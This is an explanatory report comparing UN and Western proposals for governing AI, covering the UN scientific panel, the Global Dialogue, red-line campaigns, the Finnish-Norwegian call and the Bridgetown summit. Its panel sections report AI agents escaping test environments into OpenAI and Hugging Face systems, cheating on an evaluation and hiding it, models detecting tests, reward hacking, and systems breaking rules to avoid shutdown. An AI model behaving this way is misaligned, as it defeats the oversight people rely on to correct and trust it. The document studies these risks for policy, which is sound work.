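# UN proposals for governing AI, compared with Western approaches

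## International AI governance and the bodies involved

International AI governance consists of the treaties, resolutions, technical standards, laws and voluntary pledges through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation is in charge of it. Since 2024 the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, has set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. In 2026 several governments and the UN Secretary-General proposed common rules that would go further. The United States and its allies have relied mainly on technical standards, export controls and voluntary commitments, although the European Union and the Council of Europe also have binding law.

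### Why AI raises an international question

Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, whereas an older, more specialized program might only read X-rays. A few companies, most of them based in the United States or China, make frontier models.

Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the processing work needed to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated in July 2026 that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, as The Next Web (2026)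 reported. Chip production is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

Model output is less lopsided than hardware. According to Quartz's report on the same index, the United States produced 50 "notable" models in 2025 and China produced 30, and the best American model led its best Chinese rival by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. "Notable" is a wider class than "frontier", so these counts overstate how many developers work at the very top. According to the United Nations University, over 90% of the notable models came from industry, and the developers of several of the largest systems no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time, so a government that wants to know how such a model was made has to ask the company.

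Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, argued in November 2026 that AI models may come from a few places while their risks can travel anywhere. He cites a World Bank count of 500 teams that respond to computer-security incidents in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The count measures exposure and is little evidence of how much damage AI has done so far. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, shares Gill's worry and thinks that an AI lab should be liable if its agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) hacks a bank in her country, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

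Business Standard cites a figure from the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

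An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numerical parameters set by training) anyone can download. Copies can then run on any suitable machine in any country, outside the developer's control, so an order to the developer does not affect them. The AI lifecycle is the sequence of stages an AI system goes through: design, training, testing, deployment, operation and retirement. A company can train a model in one country and serve it to customers in another from data centres in a third, so the government with authority over training may have none over use.

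### How the United Nations makes rules

The United Nations Charter, a 1945 treaty, gives each UN organ different and mostly modest powers, and it does not create a world legislature.

Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) stresses that none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss anything within the scope of the UN Charter and make recommendations to states. Recommendations on peace and security and decisions on the budget need a two-thirds majority, while most other matters need a simple majority. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, members negotiate most resolutions informally beforehand and adopt them without a vote.

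The General Assembly's recommendations do not bind states, but it does have authority within the UN. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and can create subsidiary organs. In August 2025 it used this last power to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Mila, a Montreal research institute. The Assembly cannot give such bodies powers over states that it lacks itself. A panel created by resolution can publish and advise, but it has no right to enter a data centre against the government's wishes.

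A Russian draft of November 2026 illustrates the procedure. Russia, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua proposed a 13-point resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. It went first to the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and is one of six committees that prepare drafts for the full Assembly. The text affirms the UN's central role in the global discussion of AI and calls for the protection of human rights at every stage of the use of AI systems. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that it also warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI, and that it leaves out military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with Brazil, India and China in favour.

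Sources disagree on the number of abstentions and the date of the vote. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying the Russian state agency TASS, gives 42 abstentions and 24 November. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 and 25 November, and adds that the United States and the European Union objected to the draft. In both accounts, only about 41% of the UN's members voted yes, whereas 140 countries supported a Chinese-led resolution on AI cooperation in July 2024. The full Assembly was not due to consider the text until December, so Russian headlines announcing that the UN had adopted it were premature. Even if the Assembly adopted it, the resolution would not bind any state.

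The Security Council is the only UN organ that can give states orders, because all members agree under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations or communications, and may authorise military action if those are inadequate. The Charter's general bar on UN intervention in domestic affairs does not apply to these enforcement measures. In principle, the Council could therefore declare some development in AI a threat to the peace and require states to act on it.

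A substantive decision by the UN Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against it. The United States and China, which have nine-tenths of the leading compute, can therefore each block any order about it. When the Council met on AI in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI development, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

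The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer. He appoints its staff, takes no instructions from any government and may bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks threatens international peace. He has no vote and cannot make law, but he can convene people and make proposals, and António Guterres has done a lot of both on AI. In 2023 he appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* counts among the forerunners of the scientific panel. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). A multilateral framework is one agreed among many states under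 common rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so member states and his successor will have to follow this up.

Specialised agencies are separate organisations with their own founding agreements and members, formally linked to the UN. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Mark Leon Goldberg on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that more states had signed up to it than to any other set of AI ethics principles. Article 59 of the UN Charter provides for the UN to start negotiations on new agencies where it needs them. An international AI agency could be created this way, but the process would be demanding because states would have to negotiate each of the agency's powers.

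### The legal force of resolutions, declarations and treaties

A resolution is a formal decision of a UN organ, and whether it is binding depends on which organ passed it. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except on internal matters such as the budget, while the Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member.

A declaration usually sets out principles. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations, not creating obligations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. Some declarations do have legal force. The 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong was in effect a treaty, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was not binding at first, later gained some binding force as customary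 law. Lawyers use "soft law" for declarations, principles and resolutions that states accept without a legal duty to follow them. The Global Digital Compact, a statement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024, is soft law.

A treaty is a binding written agreement that states or international organisations conclude under international law, intending to create legal rights and duties. Its title makes no difference, and the Department of Justice Canada lists "convention", "covenant", "agreement" and "protocol" as names for treaties. The weakness of treaties is that they bind a state only if it consents. After negotiators adopt a text, each state must still ratify it or take an equivalent step before it has any obligations under it.

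A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and a decision-making body, and leaves the detailed rules to later agreements, usually called protocols (InforMEA's definition of *framework convention* is similar). The standard example is the protection of the ozone layer. States agreed on a general commitment to protect it in the 1985 Vienna Convention, then added specific duties on ozone-depleting substances in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. According to the Treaty Collection's guide, this design makes treaties simpler and faster to conclude. It is attractive for AI because a technical limit written into a protocol would be easier to replace than a whole treaty. However, a state can join the convention but stay out of the protocols, and so commit to very little.

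Gill described Guterres's proposed "framework" as a structure on which countries could build national safety arrangements, and said it was neither a treaty nor a regulation. Despite the similar name, it is not a framework convention. The closing text of the Bridgetown summit has even less legal weight. Berliner Zeitung calls it a political appeal without firm funding commitments.

### Forums outside the UN, and what "Western" covers

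Much of the practical work on AI rules takes place in smaller groups.

- The G7, a club of seven large industrial democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023.
- The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy economies, has had non-binding AI principles since 2019.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, and countries outside Europe may join it.
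- The European Union can pass laws that apply directly in its 27 member states, and did so with the AI Act of 2024.
- A series of summits, at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), has brought governments and AI companies together to issue declarations and pledges.

"Western approaches" are those of the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and their allies. They range from voluntary pledges to binding law, and the governments disagree openly. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage the technology. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the same gathering that countries must build the capacity to audit AI models for themselves, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).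 The United States and the EU had also differed in Geneva in July, where the American speaker talked about adoption and economic growth and the EU's warned of a race to the bottom, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Yet both opposed the Russian draft in November.

The UN and Western approaches overlap. Western states vote in the General Assembly and hold three of the five permanent seats on the Security Council. The United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and the Better World Campaign traces that text to UNESCO's recommendation. Some of the same people are also involved in both. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, leads a series of reports that the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the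 latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Dwan describes an older divide between Western and allied groups, which treated AI mainly as a human-rights issue, and developing countries, which wanted to talk about access and growth. During the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, in which she took part, some developing countries suspected that "safety" was a pretext for keeping the technology from them. She now sees more agreement that AI's risks need to be managed.

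### Turning points, 2023 to November 2026

- July 2023: first Security Council meeting on AI
- October 2023: UN High-level Advisory Body on AI; G7 code of conduct
- November 2023: Bletchley Park summit
- March 2024: first General Assembly resolution on AI, led by the United States
- May 2024: Seoul summit
- July 2024: Chinese-led Assembly resolution on AI cooperation
- August 2024: EU AI Act enters into force
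- September 2024: Council of Europe convention opens for signature; Global Digital Compact
- February 2025: Paris summit
- August 2025: Assembly resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue
- February 2026: New Delhi summit
- 1 July 2026: scientific panel's preliminary report
- 6–7 July 2026: first Global Dialogue, Geneva
- September 2026: Security Council and General Assembly debates on AI
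- 23 November 2026: Bridgetown summit
- 24 or 25 November 2026: Second Committee vote on the Russian draft

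## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's scientific panel assesses the evidence on AI, and governments and other groups discuss what to do about it at the yearly Global Dialogue. Both began as proposals by the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom Guterres appointed in 2023.

### From the Advisory Body to resolution 79/325

In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body recommended seven measures: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a common framework for AI training data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. All seven would pool knowledge, money or skills without restraining developers.

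The members also considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one at that time. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They named no measurable threshold for this, so governments can continue to disagree about whether such an institution is needed yet.

Member states committed to the panel and the dialogue almost at once, in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, and its president launched the Dialogue on 25 September, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The resolution passed by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote. It limits both bodies to the non-military uses of AI, so autonomous weapons are outside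 their remit. This is a considerable gap, because an army can use the same general-purpose model as a bank to find flaws in software.

### The panel's members and mandate

The 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, as Shein reported in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026). The Secretary-General proposed the list and the General Assembly confirmed it in February 2026, this time by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States objects in principle to a UN role in governing AI, but many of its allies voted in favour.

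Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

The panel must publish a summary report every year and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger and set out possible responses but cannot tell governments which to choose. UN News (2026) describes the role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The panel cannot demand a company's test results or stop the release of a model.

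AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the UN scientific panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas no UN official or member state approves what the AI panel writes, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The AI panel can therefore publish faster and more freely, but governments can dispute its findings with less awkwardness than they can dispute a climate summary they approved.

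The panel's funding is less secure than its formal independence. Its secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, coordinates the secretariat, but the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

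The panel first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in about three months, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Its members reviewed existing research and ran no experiments. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included, though no member had to endorse every point. The first full report is due in 2027.

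In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel advises caution about such figures because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, and many older tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very good model from a better one.

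A more serious problem for regulators is that some models can detect tests. Such a model could behave well during a safety check and then act differently in use. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves.

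The panel is equally wary of claims about AI's benefits. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in maths practice by 48%, and a version that gave guided hints raised them by 127%. In a later test of what the pupils had learned, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, so it had helped them do the exercises but not learn the maths. Language is another obstacle. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Findings like these explain why many developing countries want money and expertise as well as access to models.

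The most alarming finding is that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

The panel acknowledges gaps in its knowledge, including how AI affects employment. American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI saw employment fall by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also does not know how much AI helps people without state backing make biological weapons. It found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, but very little measurement of whether any of them work. It suggests combining binding and voluntary rules, but has no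 evidence that would settle whether the UN's approach or Washington's is better.

All this leaves policymakers with what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma". They may write the wrong rules if they act early, but they may be too late to prevent harm if they wait for proof. The idea comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also leads and which the panel cites on several central points, so the two documents should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

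In a few places the members come close to giving advice, despite their mandate. They call a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option", and they assume that the UN is the foremost forum for risks of this scale. That assumption is a political judgement, and the United States, which voted against the panel's list of members, would not share it.

### The Hugging Face incident and the September brief

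Between May and July 2026, AI agents escaped their restricted environment during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They got into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The agents were cheating on an evaluation and tried to hide it, according to the panel's page on its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

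The panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In it, "loss of control" means a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in this case.

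A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what the user or developer intends. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's account of how this differs from an ordinary mistake. If a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, a more capable model will probably do better. But more capability can make matters worse when a model's actions consistently serve the wrong goal, because the system gets better at reaching that goal and concealing what it is doing.

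Training can produce such goals without anyone intending it. Developers reward a model for scoring well on a task, and the model may find a way to score well without doing it (reward hacking) or interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering).

The panel accepts two readings of the incident. The more immediate is that basic cybersecurity lapsed, which can be fixed. The graver is that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety rules and hide it, in which case better security may not stop agents that understand how it works. Bengio stressed that this happened in "a real system, not a laboratory". The systems the agents entered were real, but the agents were in training and tests at the time, so the contrast is somewhat overstated. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* adds that the state of the guardrails in the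 test was a matter of design, which leaves people partly responsible.

One incident cannot show how likely a worse one is, and the panel does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also points out that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

In the brief, the panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, as options for governments, without making recommendations. It observes that no single company or country sees enough AI failures to spot every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports across borders. It also raises the possibility that unsafe AI now threatens the shared security of states, which would make it more than a problem for companies to manage internally. The panel is not allowed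 to make recommendations, so this is about as close as it can come to saying that the Advisory Body's condition for a stronger institution is nearly met.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue is supposed to turn the panel's evidence into a political discussion. The President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, to chair the first one. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums, though Estonia is an EU member.

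Months of consultations on several continents came first. The co-chairs circulated a draft of the themes and structure, and the United Nations invited written submissions from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* describes workshops where experts from several regions asked for a rights-based approach and for cooperation on standards and data. The experts also argued that countries cannot effectively govern what they lack the capacity to build. This is too strong as a general rule, since many countries regulate medicines they do not manufacture, although doing so requires people who can interpret the trial results.

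Accounts of attendance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. By either count, most UN members attended. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists a first morning with an hour for the scientific panel, two hours for governments and an hour for other groups, followed by parallel thematic sessions in the afternoon.

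Governments wanted different things from the meeting. The EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke of AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found that the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and that the statements by Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Japan's omission suggests that the split is not simply between Western countries and others. EJIL: Talk! saw the best prospect of real commitments in access to AI technology, together with each country's ability to set conditions on it. It found very little in the statements about where states should deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

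The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September that identified four areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. De Mooij writes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the protection of children stood out among the recurring themes. Few governments would dispute these points, and none of the points would impose any obligation on frontier developers.

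The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 under new co-chairs, who are expected to work towards common understandings on the priorities for international AI governance. This is harder than summarising what participants said.

### Whether evidence and participation must come first

Two years after the Global Digital Compact, the panel and the Dialogue have placed no duties on any state or company. Their defenders usually argue that rules need facts that all sides accept, and that rules written by a few countries will have little legitimacy in the others. De Mooij, whose centre at New York University follows the process closely, thinks the UN's advantage is its universality, but admits that this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every state will accept.

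Climate policy offers a precedent for putting evidence first. The IPCC began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, and states agreed a framework convention on climate change in 1992. But AI can change a lot in four years. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, it would double seven to twelve times in that period. Shared evidence also does not guarantee strong obligations, since the climate convention left its parties free to do very little for years afterwards.

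The weaker part of the defence is its assumption that the evidence can come before any obligation. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company, but a few firms hold the most important facts about AI. For its September brief, the panel drew on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose, on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and on wider research. If the companies had said nothing, the panel would have had no right to ask. Good shared evidence therefore requires some duty to report serious incidents and to give outside experts access, and governments cannot sensibly put off that duty until the evidence is complete.

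The case for universal participation is stronger. The major discussions elsewhere leave out 118 countries, and in Geneva many governments got a hearing that they do not get at the G7 or the OECD. If the UN later proposes binding rules, it will need those governments to ratify them. However, attending does not commit a government to anything, and the presence of these governments does not bring in the two countries whose companies build nearly all the leading models.

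Guterres no longer treats gathering evidence as a step to finish before governments act. He told them "Do not wait" when the panel presented its findings in July (UN News, 2026), and by the Bridgetown summit in November he was asking them for a framework within a year. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had already called in January for a Dialogue designed around action. An agreement in May 2027 to report serious AI incidents to the panel would be a modest start. It would need no new agency, and it would give the panel facts it now gets only when a company decides to publish them.

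## Proposals for common rules across the life of an AI system

Since September 2025, campaigners, a group of governments, Singapore and the UN Secretary-General have asked for common rules that, unlike a duty to report serious incidents, would apply before something goes wrong. These rules would usually begin with testing before a company releases a model. The UN had already defined the AI lifecycle that they would have to cover.

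### How the UN defines the lifecycle

The definition comes from the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), usually called resolution 78/265. The United States led the drafting, and another 54 states had co-sponsored the text by 11 March 2024. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that more than 120 other states backed it when the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March.

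The resolution divides the AI lifecycle into eleven stages: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. These fit into the six broader stages introduced earlier, with training as part of development, and sale and procurement as part of deployment. Because it includes sale and procurement, the resolution applies to buyers as well as developers, so a health ministry that buys a diagnostic chatbot shares responsibility for it. The resolution covers only non-military systems.

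States agreed on specifics for only some of these stages. They encouraged measures to identify, test for and reduce risks before deployment, and channels for users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents after it. The firmest wording is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. That paragraph restricts use, so a company could still build and train such a system.

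The safety provisions are weak even for soft law, and a government that did nothing could plausibly claim to have followed the resolution. The Assembly "encourages" governments to act where appropriate and in line with national priorities. On testing, it asks them only to encourage the practice.

The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, objected that the resolution frames AI positively and does not sufficiently recognise its risks. The preamble supports this objection, since it covers discrimination, threats to privacy and reliable information, accidents and malicious actors, but omits the danger that motivates most of the later proposals, which is that people could lose control of an AI system.

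### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In this debate, a red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Two civil society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which they launched at the General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

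Over 200 people had signed the call by 23 September 2025, according to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha. By 30 July 2026 the organisers counted more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations. Only individuals and organisations can sign, so the call commits no government. Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Z.ai, a Chinese AI company; and Bengio and Ressa, who now co-chair the UN scientific panel. The organisers want that panel to publish a brief on which red lines would be clear and verifiable. A government that opposes red lines could point out that both co-chairs had already endorsed them.

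The organisers give examples of possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Some concern what people do with AI, such as handing it the decision to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern what a system can do by itself, such as copying itself without human authorisation. Unlike resolution 78/265, the list includes military uses.

Diplomats and scientists would have to write the actual definitions, and the examples suggest this would be hard. One would ban deploying AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. A model that explains university chemistry facilitates this a little, so negotiators would have to decide how much help is too much. Another would cover models that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This depends partly on how fast defenders work, so the rule could cover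 a model one year but not the next.

Under the organisers' plan, a treaty would bind states, which would then license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations under national law. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, could check compliance. This is the most demanding proposal and the only one that would clearly forbid companies to develop certain systems.

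The organisers cite four earlier treaties to show that such a treaty is possible. Rivals concluded the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, and smaller states concluded the Mine Ban Treaty and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons without the largest military powers. The Cold War treaties are the better precedents because the rivals themselves joined. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly leave out most frontier developers.

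The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each of their six workshops, held in five countries. "Independently" overstates it, because one campaign convened all the workshops. Still, agreement on a list of topics is a reasonable start for a negotiation.

The deadline is less strict than it sounds, because the organisers say in their answers to common questions that they would accept a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations by the end of 2026, or a ministerial statement that launches them. They had also hoped that the July Dialogue in Geneva would produce a document with clear red lines, but it ended with a summary by its co-chairs. In late November, with five weeks left, Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a much softer framework.

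### The Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, led a shorter appeal from governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It appeared on 21 September 2026 with 22 names, representing 20 states and the European Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November the list had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues.

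None of the five permanent members of the Security Council was among the first signatories. The Swiss site cash.ch noted in particular that the United States and China were absent. Most of the first signatories therefore use frontier models but have little direct authority over the companies that make them, though the EU can set conditions for access to its large market.

The leaders ask companies to write transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They say governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations. They also say UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards,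 enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold (a defined level of dangerous ability).

The Call is a non-binding political statement, so it is unclear what "mandatory" testing means. It could mean that governments should require testing by law, or that companies should require it in their own procedures, which would leave each company free to change the rule. The Call does not say who counts as a qualified evaluator or how much access is sufficient. It also sets no thresholds, does not say who would measure whether a model had crossed one, and specifies only a meeting if that happened.

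This vagueness probably helped bring in governments as different as Norway and Bahrain. It also makes the number of signatories weak evidence of support for any particular rule, because a government that wants a strong inspectorate and one that wants an occasional conference can both sign a promise to explore.

### Singapore's idea of a framework convention

Six days later, on 27 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should consider all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* calls this a proposal, but he told Singaporean reporters afterwards that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary. He named no co-sponsors and, as far as CNA reports, offered no draft.

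Balakrishnan wants rigorous testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly. The limits on autonomy go further than the Call for Control, which Singapore had also signed. Such a limit might let an AI agent prepare a bank transfer but require a person to approve it. It would still apply after release, when the system may no longer behave as it did in testing.

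He rejected a halt to development because he thinks it is too late for one, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already have frontier models. He also thinks the world may need an international institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications standards.

A framework convention would bind the states that ratified it, so it would have more legal force than the Call for Control or Guterres's framework. But almost everything that would determine how much it required of those states is undecided. Balakrishnan did not say which duties would go in the convention and which in protocols, or how many ratifications it would need to enter into force.

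He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of trust between countries, and suggests starting with scientific cooperation. Governments that disagree about regulation could still develop comparable tests and quickly report serious incidents to each other. This is sensible, but they could do both without a convention. A treaty is justified only if there is something states will not do, or will not keep doing, unless they are legally obliged to.

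### The Bridgetown summit and Guterres's framework

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Berliner Zeitung, more than 250 people took part, including representatives of governments, AI companies and research bodies. Guterres asked there for a framework within a year. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, reports that he wants it to be globally inclusive, based on principles and backed by "independent and credible" oversight.

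allAfrica gives six elements of the framework:

- safety measures that countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing
- agreed standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- outside evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise apply the rest

According to allAfrica, Guterres asked states to "begin discussions" on the framework. This is a much weaker request than developing one within a year, because states could satisfy it by holding a first meeting.

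The framework is neither a treaty nor regulation, as Gill has said. In his opening speech, Guterres asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one approach would suit everyone, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). If two countries test the same model for its ability to plan a cyberattack, for example, each should be able to understand and use the other's result. This would spare small countries a lot of duplicated work.

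He also wants countries to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. The scientific panel had published a brief the day before on the value of testing models in a country's own languages. Models still perform far worse in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A safety test in English may miss a failure that matters in Barbados, which is a good reason not to leave all evaluation to the countries where developers are based.

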